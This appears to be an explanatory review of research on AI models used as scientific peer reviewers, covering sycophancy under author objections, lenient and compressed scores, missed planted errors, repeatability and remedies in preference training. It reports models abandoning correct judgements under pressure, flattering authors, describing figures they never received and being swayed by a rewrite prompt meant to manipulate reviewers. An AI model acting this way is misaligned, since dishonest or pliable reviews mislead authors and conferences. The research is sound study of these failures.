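A good reviewer rarely abandons a correct judgment when an author merely objects, but often corrects a wrong one when the author provides evidence. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 70.5% of its right answers when a user merely suggested a wrong one, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it received evidence. Qwen3-8B dropped only 17.1% of its right answers and still corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones under the same conditions.

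### Contradicted in conversation

Sharma and colleagues had shown that chatbots' feedback follows the view a user states first. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied what happens when the user disagrees after the model has answered. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. When two models disagreed, the researchers used one model's answer as an objection to the other's. The challenged answer was right in about half of the cases, and the objection was right in the rest.

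The objections came in six forms. Three were neutrally worded and included either the other model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. The other three imitated casual users by asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting an answer, by stating what the answer should be, or by briefly disputing a specific step in the reasoning. For comparison, each model also judged its own response and the opposing one side by side, with no user contradicting it.

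The table shows how often the models adopted the opposing answer, averaged over all eight.

| How the models met the opposing view | When their first answer was right | When their first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Objection with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Objection with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
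| "Are you sure?" plus an answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual remark about one step | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be" plus an answer | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation than when they compared the same two arguments side by side. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers in conversation and 43% side by side, while GPT-4.1 gave up 24% and 13%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and DeepSeek V3's difference was small enough to be chance. So a model can pick the better argument in a comparison and still abandon it when a user objects.

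The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every row, so they weren't agreeing blindly. The quality of the argument mattered too. Another model graded the reasoning on both sides out of 25 in 319 cases. On average, the models' reasoning scored 2.58 points higher than the objection's when they held firm and 0.89 points lower when they gave way.

Yet the most persuasive objection contained no argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive style, which may be part of the reason. But the neutral objections also included an instruction for the model to consider its earlier analysis, while the casual one only stated an answer. A model might also treat "the answer should be C" as a correction from someone with the answer key.

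Giving way improved accuracy in this experiment because about half of the first answers were wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and a user challenged every answer with full reasoning for a different one, accuracy would fall to about 56% at the average rates in the table. Giving way would likewise reduce accuracy most for a reviewer whose criticisms are mostly sound, although real authors presumably object more often to mistaken criticisms.

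### Tests on newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Who Flips?* on seven models, including GPT-5.1. They challenged only correct answers and presented the opposing argument without saying that a user disagreed. The models still switched answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Longer arguments were more persuasive to only some of the models, whereas Kim and Khashabi found that more reasoning persuaded all of theirs more. Some of the switching is probably gullibility rather than sycophancy, since no one in the conversation had taken a side.

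*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested how thirteen models checked students' solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. In the main test, the solution was correct, but the student insisted it was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was. To give way, a model had to invent a fault, rather than drop one as a reviewer usually does when giving way to an author.

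Even on problems they had solved themselves, some models often rejected the correct solution. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash. But when a student neutrally asked about a solution with a planted error, every model found the error at least 90% of the time. A model that is good at finding errors may therefore still give way under pressure. The test may overstate sycophancy, because the student also claimed that the professor and the answer key disagreed with the solution, which is a reason to doubt it. The test also didn't include neutral questions about correct solutions, so some models might have rejected those solutions even without pressure.

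Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the objection and subtracted the answers that changed anyway. In arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any new work. When the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

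Which model gave way most also depended on how the user objected. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A review model might therefore keep its verdict when an author objects in one way but change it when the author objects in another.

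An AI reviewer can also be too firm. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The suggested answer was right in half the cases, so Opus 5 ignored many good corrections as well as bad ones. An author with a valid complaint might find the model very hard to convince.

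### AI and human reviewers after a rebuttal

The most direct evidence about papers comes from *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 100 ICLR 2025 papers, ranging from rejected papers to orals, before and after objections that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.42 for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT-5.1). They rose for 81% of the papers according to the study's text, but 89% according to a figure caption.

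This result fills in only part of the two-by-two table, because the researchers didn't test replies that contained evidence or establish which of the original criticisms were right. Some of the higher scores may have been deserved. But according to the study, no score fell, and if the models had taken a fair second look at the papers, they would probably have lowered at least a few.

Human reviewers change their scores less often. ICLR's website shows only final scores, so Kargaran and colleagues saved the earlier ones for comparison. After the rebuttal period, 81% of review scores were unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and about 1% fell. In the dataset behind *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), reviewers changed 29.7% of their overall scores, mostly by half a point.

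When ICLR reviewers raised a score, they raised it by 1.7 points on average, partly because the conference's scale skipped some numbers. Across all reviews where the authors joined the discussion, the average rise comes to roughly 0.35 points in 2024 and 0.5 in 2025. The two AI reviewers thus raised their scores about as much after empty objections as human reviewers did after real replies, many of which included new experiments or explanations. The comparison is rough because the papers and scales differ.

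Human reviewers also seem to respond to the content of a reply. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label authors' strategies in a sample of 4,000 papers, and found that evidence was associated with higher scores while vague defences were not. This doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded anyone, because authors with good evidence may also have had better papers.

Human reviewers don't respond to reasons alone, either. The other reviewers' scores predicted a score increase better than any of the authors' strategies did, and part of the change may come from reviewers adjusting their scores to match one another's. Replies that simply agreed or disagreed were also associated with higher scores. That category includes both authors who conceded a point and authors who flatly denied it, so it can't show whether denials without reasons work on people.

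### Is preference training to blame?

Shapira and colleagues told Claude and GPT models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's wrong suggestion about equally often in both cases, so the tests showed little sign that they were trying to please the user. If AI reviewers behave the same way, one that drops a sound criticism when the author objects may be giving the author's word too much weight, and it would do so even if the author never saw the result.

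Preference training doesn't consistently make models more likely to give way. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. They measured how often a model replaced a right answer to a maths or medical question with a wrong one after a user objected.

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training |
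|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training raised the rate at which one model changed its answers after an objection, and lowered it in two others. The high rates after pretraining are puzzling, because Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models rarely drop an answer when a user objects. Pretrained models often answer inconsistently, so the objection may not have caused some of the changes that Yang and colleagues counted.

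Ma and colleagues used DPO to teach models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1's rate of giving way by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced by 53.7 points the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers after seeing evidence. A review model trained this way might resist authors' mistaken objections but also ignore valid ones.

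## Can a generous reviewer still tell good papers from bad ones?

Some generous reviewers can still tell good papers from bad ones, but others can't. In the experiment by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 scored ICLR papers 2.5 points higher than people did, but its scores still correlated at 0.62 with the human averages. With only 50 papers, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.8. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL were even more generous, and their scores were almost unrelated to the human ones. A conference could correct for GPT-5's generosity by requiring a higher score for acceptance, but no cutoff would make the other two models' scores useful.

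### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a reviewer reliable may mean that the scores are at the right level, that the scores separate strong papers from weak ones, that the reviews catch real errors, or that a second review would give the same result. A reviewer can have one of these qualities and entirely lack another. The last column of the table shows how a reviewer who gives every paper a 7 out of 10 would do on each.

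| Property | Usual measure | A reviewer who always gives a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Average difference from human scores | Too generous at most conferences |
| Discrimination | Correlation with human scores, or how often an accepted paper outscores a rejected one | None |
| Error detection | Share of known errors that the review reports, and the number of false alarms | Depends on the text of the review |
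| Repeatability | How often a second review gives the same score | Perfect |

A model's scores can be close to human reviewers' scores on average but far from them on individual papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), which covers 7,083 ICLR papers and four models, treats a close average, a close score for each paper and a similar ranking of the papers as three separate claims.

### Shift and compression

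A reviewer who shifts scores by adding two points to every paper may look as lenient on average as one who compresses them by giving nearly every paper the same score.

The August 2026 audit by Emad Alharbi, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, contains an extreme case of compression. Alharbi took 50 ICLR 2026 papers that human reviewers had scored as clear rejects, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear accepts. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the text of each paper three times. The second row of the table is invented for comparison.

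| Reviewer | Clear rejections | Borderline | Clear accepts | Chance that a clear accept outscores a clear rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 99% |
| Someone who adds 2 points | 5.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 99% |
| The two models | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 | at most 56% |

The last column is an illustration. It assumes that each score has a random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point. If the averages of two groups differ by $\Delta$, the chance that a paper from the better group gets the higher score is

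$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding two points to every score leaves $\Delta$ alone, so a conference could move its threshold from 6 to 8 and accept the same papers as before.

Compression reduces $\Delta$, which makes good papers harder to tell from bad ones unless the random errors shrink in proportion. If the models' errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, a clear accept would outscore a clear rejection at most 68% of the time. With a standard deviation of one point, a conference would need to average about 135 reviews of each paper to reach 95%. Averaging would work this well only if the errors were independent, which is unlikely when one model writes all the reviews.

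When the models also received the papers' figures, Qwen's average scores varied slightly more, ranging from 7.5 to 8.1, but their order didn't help separate good papers from bad ones. Qwen gave its highest average to an extra group of 15 papers that human reviewers had scored only 5.6 on average.

Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, giving it each paper and a pair of reviews. Its decisions matched ICLR's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of 6 or more. Since the averages were above 7, that rule would accept almost everything, so 60.6% may mostly reflect the share of these papers that ICLR had accepted.

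Scores can also bunch together at a reasonable level. Clanuwat found that AgentReview, a system that simulates a reviewing committee, gave mostly scores between 4 and 6, so a check for leniency alone would have revealed little wrong with it. But scores from the framework can still reflect quality somewhat. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the framework to build a review agent with the model DeepSeek-R1, and the agent's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores. Their test was fairly easy, because it used 50 rejected papers with low scores and 50 accepted papers with high ones.

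### Planted errors

Alharbi's test of error detection used 145 errors planted in 55 papers, so it didn't depend on human scores. Each error was contradicted by evidence elsewhere in the paper. In one type, the abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results reported 2.25. In another, the paper called a method "significantly" better despite a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. A review got credit only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong.

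| Model and input | Errors found, ordinary prompt | Errors found, prompt to cross-check claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| Overall | 12.1% | 22.2% |

The ordinary prompt produced very uneven results. Working from text alone, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither model ever detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising.

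When the models received a paper's figures along with its text, both gave higher scores, and the share of errors found fell. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the figure that contradicted it. In half of the text-only reviews, the models described figures they had never received, although the form told them to write "not assessable".

The prestige of authors' universities doesn't explain Qwen's and Pixtral's generous scores. Qwen's average was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 when Alharbi added authors from famous universities and 7.38 when the universities were obscure and invented. Pixtral's scores hardly changed either.

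The audit tested only these two models, and both are now old. Pixtral also judged whether the reviews had found the errors, but people who checked 63 of its verdicts agreed with 92.1% of them. Alharbi doesn't report false alarms or a human detection rate, so we can't tell how many errors the models invented or whether people would have done better.

### Human and AI scores at ICLR

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined AI reviews that people had submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the researchers compared how well the average human score and the average AI score predicted the conference's decision.

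The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. Scoring at random would give an AUC of about 0.5. Human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710, so the AI scores did help distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, but noticeably less well than the human scores.

The comparison somewhat favours the human scores. Area chairs read the reviews before deciding, and they may have given less weight to a review that looked machine-written. Some papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews, which makes the human average steadier. But the people who submitted the AI reviews could have changed the scores, so a fully automatic reviewer might have done worse.

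In one experiment, researchers had AI agents review 60 papers from the same conference. GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with the human scores. With so few papers, the true correlation with human scores could be zero or as high as 0.39.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

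A conference asks several people to review each paper partly because their mistakes tend to cancel out. This works less well when the reviewers think alike. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With $\rho = 0.49$, eight reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than about two. This is only a rough guide to AI reviewers, because some of the correlation between their scores comes from agreeing about real strengths and weaknesses.

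AI reviews also resemble one another in their text more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Human reviews of the same paper scored 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. For reviews of different papers, the scores were 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1.

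Stock questions account for part of this. The words "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A question that suits any paper does little to distinguish good papers from bad ones. The AI reviews that people had submitted were much closer to the human level of similarity across papers, at 0.486 compared with 0.467 for all other reviews.

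A panel of different models does better than the formula suggests. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. A normal reviewing team is roughly that size, so such a panel might be a decent way to judge a paper's overall standing.

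It was worse at finding specific problems. All eight reviews together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, although this count excluded weaknesses that only the models had noticed. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings, so a conference would be wrong to take growing agreement among the models as a reason for more confidence in their ratings.

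Studies comparing the content of AI and human reviews have also had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 BMJ Open articles in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Better prose, better scores

A reviewer can also separate papers by the wrong feature. Baumann and colleagues gave a GPT model a paper's source file and its first AI review, asked it to rewrite the paper, and sent the result back to the AI reviewers. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale without any new experiments. Random variation can't explain an average rise across randomly chosen papers.

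Most of the edits were stylistic. The rewritten papers used more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Clearer writing may deserve a slightly higher score, but the substantive edits were mostly invented interpretations that the results didn't support. One of the four prompts also told the rewriter to manipulate the reviewer, so the average isn't purely an effect of honest polishing.

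Errors caused by writing style do more harm when a reviewer's scores are compressed into a narrow range. A reviewer who scores clear accepts 3.4 points above clear rejections can still tell them apart despite an error of 0.45 points. If Alharbi's two models reacted to style as strongly, rewriting a weak paper would raise its score by more than twice the gap between their average scores for rejected and accepted papers.

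Li, Gu and colleagues found an even stronger preference for machine-written papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had a system based on DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. Their review agent scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. Human reviewers didn't share this preference.

The machine-written papers contained no real experiments, because running them would have been too slow. The system predicted the results instead. The agent that had reached a correlation of 0.50 on human-written papers therefore favoured papers whose evidence a model had made up. A good correlation on past submissions doesn't guarantee good judgement once authors write differently.

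The researchers attribute the preference partly to style, since the machine-written papers were more concise and used more varied and complex language. They also found that the reviewer still gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness after several revisions, although human readers considered these papers valuable. But human readers agreed that revisions based on the AI reviews had improved papers, so some of the higher scores after rewriting probably reflected real improvement.

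### Scoring the same paper again

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on an October 2026 University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of one another for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

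Voss considers it a basic failure if a reviewer's score for the same paper moves by even one point between two readings. This seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model with the same 94% chance of giving its usual score on every paper would pass the test on only about 54% of them.

Human decisions are far from repeatable. According to *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), a NeurIPS experiment in which two groups reviewed the same papers implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again. For ICLR, simulations based on the actual reviews gave figures of 75% for 2017 and 66% for 2020.

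These results come from different people, though, so they should be compared with results from different AI models, which disagree a lot. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average scores ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku to 8.43 for a model called Jev. Replacing a model with its successor can also change the scores a lot, as it did for Claude Opus, so a correction for a constant shift works only until the next update. Guo therefore argues that conferences should record which version they use and check their thresholds before relying on it.

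A reviewer can also be consistent because it rates almost every paper favorably. Jev changed its rating on a second review for only about 5% of the papers, which made it one of the two most consistent models in the study, but it rated 99% of the papers as at least a weak accept. ICLR was accepting 27.4% of submissions at the time.

A very strict model can also give consistent grades without telling good papers from bad ones. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models graded the research of AI agents four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on some of the later decisions, partly because it never let a submission past the first two hurdles. Opus was more consistent on individual items in the grading lists, but a submission had to pass every item to clear a hurdle, so a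 single changed answer could reverse the result.

### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers can remove the effect of generosity entirely by asking a model which of two pieces of work is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. The lowest score was about 41%, which *TASTE* also counts as no better than chance.

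With 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure also overstates how well people do. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The higher figure applies to the pairs that remained after discussion, once Baig and colleagues had kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores.

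Still, the models did poorly on pairs for which people had a clear favourite, and leniency can't be the reason. Baig and colleagues identify two better explanations. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall result implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

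Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with more thinking. Its accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. A proposal is much shorter than a paper and contains no results, so these failures can't come from losing track of a long document.

### Which of these weaknesses could preference training cause?

These studies also tested only finished models, but some of the weaknesses fit preference training much better than others.

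A preference for praise could easily produce a shift, but it could also produce compression. Suppose raters reward any review that recommends acceptance, however enthusiastic it is. Author-outcome bias is roughly this kind of preference. Before training, a model recommends accepting a weak paper 50% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. A bonus of 0.3 for acceptance at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. The model now recommends accepting the weak paper 95% of the time and the strong one 99.7% of the time. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to less than 5 because the strong paper's acceptance rate was already close to 100%.

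But a model that can't tell papers apart will also give them similar scores, as in the earlier example of guessing the mean. This explanation is plausible for Alharbi's two models because they often missed plain contradictions planted in the text. A model that was only flattering authors would detect a false number but leave it out of the review.

Limited reading explains the missed errors better. Finding a contradiction means connecting a sentence in the abstract with a table many pages later, and scientists have noticed AI reviewers losing track of long papers. The models also found fewer errors when they had figures to process. The cross-checking prompt nearly doubled the number of errors found, so the models had missed some errors because they weren't checking for them. Preference training may have contributed to this, since a rater who doesn't check a paper's numbers can't reward a model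 for checking them.

The bias towards polished prose is more likely to come from preference training, because reward models tend to overvalue jargon. But familiarity could also produce this bias. When a GPT model had rewritten a paper, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which suggests that models partly favour text resembling their own.

Preference training might even make a model's scores more repeatable, because it concentrates the model's answers on the few that earn the most reward. If the most rewarded answer is a generous 7, the scores become steadier but less informative.

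## What can keep a trained reviewer from flattering authors?

A developer can try to prevent flattery by changing the ratings a review model learns from, the reward used to train it, or the instructions it receives when it reviews a paper. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from simulations and general-purpose models, not from models trained to review. Several look promising, but a remedy for one bias can create another, and a model that no longer flatters may be harsh instead.

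### Asking authors before they know the verdict

Authors can't reward a review for recommending acceptance if they haven't seen the recommendation. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) therefore proposes that conferences release each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. They would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. The conference would release the weaknesses and scores only after authors had submitted these ratings, which they could not then change.

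The proposal is about human reviewers, who could earn badges for good ratings. A developer could train a review model on the same ratings, which should contain much less author-outcome bias. But authors would have rated only the positive half of the review, so their ratings wouldn't show whether the weaknesses were correct and couldn't teach a model to find flaws. The easiest way to earn a better rating might be to write more about the strengths. Authors might also guess the verdict from a short list of strengths.

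Kim, Lee and Lee anticipate some of this. They suggest limiting the length of the first part and exempting reviewers of papers with few strengths, and they expect authors to rate a bare list of compliments poorly. That expectation seems optimistic, since people in the experiments on personal conflicts rated supportive replies higher. The scheme is untested, and its designers recommend trying it first at a workshop or in a small track.

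### Comparing ratings with the same recommendation

If authors have already seen the verdict, a developer can correct their ratings afterwards. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, treat each rating as a sum of three terms:

$$y_{ij} = x_i + b_{ij} + z_{ij}.$$

For review models, $y_{ij}$ is the rating that author $j$ gives model $i$, $x_i$ is the true quality of the model's reviews, $b_{ij}$ is the bias caused by the recommendation, and $z_{ij}$ is random noise. The developer needs to know only the direction of the bias, not its size. Authors told "accept" are biased at least as favourably as those told "reject".

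The simplest correction is to compare ratings only among reviews with the same recommendation. In this invented example, ten authors rate each of two models. Model B's reviews are half a point better whatever they recommend, but Model A recommends acceptance much more often. The 1.4-point gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting reviews is the one measured at NeurIPS.

| | Model A | Model B |
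|---|---|---|
| Average rating of accepting reviews | 5.0 (8 reviews) | 5.5 (2 reviews) |
| Average rating of rejecting reviews | 3.6 (2 reviews) | 4.1 (8 reviews) |
| Plain average | 4.72 | 4.38 |
| Average with equal weight for each recommendation | 4.30 | 4.80 |

The plain average puts the lenient model first. With equal weights, the better model leads by half a point, which is its true advantage.

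Wang and colleagues also developed a more general method that estimates bias and quality together, using the data to decide how much of the variation to attribute to bias. In simulations, it did better than the plain average when bias was unevenly distributed, but worse when there was no bias. In one comparison where the ratings contained both bias and noise, it also did worse than the simple correction. The tests used simulated ratings, some based on real course grades, so it isn't clear how well either method would work on authors' ratings of reviews.

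The same idea works for preference pairs. Suppose authors add a bonus $b$ to any review that recommends acceptance. If two such reviews have merits $q_1$ and $q_2$, their rewards differ by $(q_1+b)-(q_2+b)=q_1-q_2$, so the bonus cancels.

Using only pairs of reviews with matching recommendations shrinks the dataset. A paper with two accepting and two rejecting reviews gives six possible pairs, but only two have matching recommendations. The model also learns nothing directly from these pairs about which papers deserve acceptance, so a model that starts out lenient may stay lenient. And when both reviews recommend rejection, authors may still prefer the gentler one.

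### Raters with no stake in the paper

At NeurIPS, raters who hadn't written the paper didn't strongly prefer reviews that recommended acceptance, but their ratings were noisy. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that for every unit of variance in ratings that came from review quality, differences in raters' generosity added 0.43 units among fellow reviewers and 0.78 among authors. Other inconsistency added 1.47 units.

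By these estimates, quality accounts for only about a third of the variance in fellow reviewers' individual ratings. If $n$ of them rate each review independently, the share rises to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.90/n},$$

which is about 72% for five raters. That is more people than usually review a paper, although rating a review takes less time than writing one.

"Quality" in this calculation means whatever the raters agree on. If they all like long reviews, averaging their ratings will make that bias more reliable instead of removing it. A developer who uses third-party raters would still need to compare reviews of similar length.

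### Penalising agreement

A developer who can't get better ratings can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ as before (the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's flattering reviews and its other reviews), the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

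In the earlier example of a seriously flawed paper, training raised flattery from 50% to 95%. The formula gives 0.3 as the smallest penalty, which makes the two reviews' rewards equal and so only returns flattery to 50%. The raters' liking for praise had added 0.8 to the reward, and a penalty that large would reduce flattery to less than 1%.

Deciding which reviews to penalise is also hard. For a review model, the equivalent of agreeing with a false belief is giving undeserved praise, and recognising that requires knowing how good the paper is. Penalising all praise would teach the model to be harsh about good papers too. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a model in training may exploit the mistakes of whatever detects the agreement. They derived the penalty mathematically but didn't test it.

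In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested an agreement penalty as one of five parts of a reward for small open models. Each training question came with one of two sets of evidence, which supported opposite answers. In most versions, the prompt also included an authority who insisted on one answer. GRPO rewarded the model for following the evidence and for answering as it would have without the authority's pressure. The agreement penalty applied to hedging and to agreeing with the authority's opinion.

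The researchers then used Sharma and colleagues' feedback test to measure how much more positive each model's feedback on a text was when the user claimed to have written it.

| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.093 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | −0.018 |

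The gap shrank by 59–71% in the first four models, even though the training included no feedback on users' own work. This is the most encouraging result for review models. Llama 3.1 started with almost no gap and ended up slightly harsher on users' own texts. With only 200 test cases, this could be either chance or over-correction.

Without safeguards, the training shrank answers to fewer than 60 tokens of hedging, so the researchers added a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and used a fairly heavy KL penalty. The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the authority, so justified agreement depends on the other rewards. The main results cover sycophancy and the use of evidence, and don't show whether the models became less helpful in general.

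### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward can push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with three billion parameters and penalised it for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A review model penalised for praise might similarly use more jargon, or more of anything else that its reward model overvalues.

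A developer could easily miss this, because the usual check is to run the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and a model in training will write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that creates a new bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward and checking how the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of their answers change.

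Reported side effects are often small, but they may not include this kind of damage. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* retrained reward models to reduce their preference for length, jargon and vagueness together. The measured preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human level of 20.9%. Scores on a standard reward-model benchmark, which uses a fixed set of answers, fell by about 0.9%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong. Its method was often the most accurate on both these and ordinary answers.

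Older corrections for length bias had a clearer drawback. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), they often made reward models more accurate where the bias had misled them and less accurate where it had helped. Correcting for a bias towards praise could likewise make a reward model better at judging weak papers but worse at judging strong ones. PaperCritic's developers rewarded correct criticism instead, an approach that avoids rewarding praise in the first place.

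### Better instructions

A conference that uses somebody else's model can change the prompt but not the training. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions from 1 to 10. The models received either no guidelines or the official guidelines of NeurIPS, ICLR or ARR, a reviewing system for computational linguistics. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite the guidelines as short instructions. The table gives some of the root mean squared errors, which measure how far a model's scores typically are from the average human score.

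| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS | NeurIPS, rewritten | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 3.18 | 3.27 |
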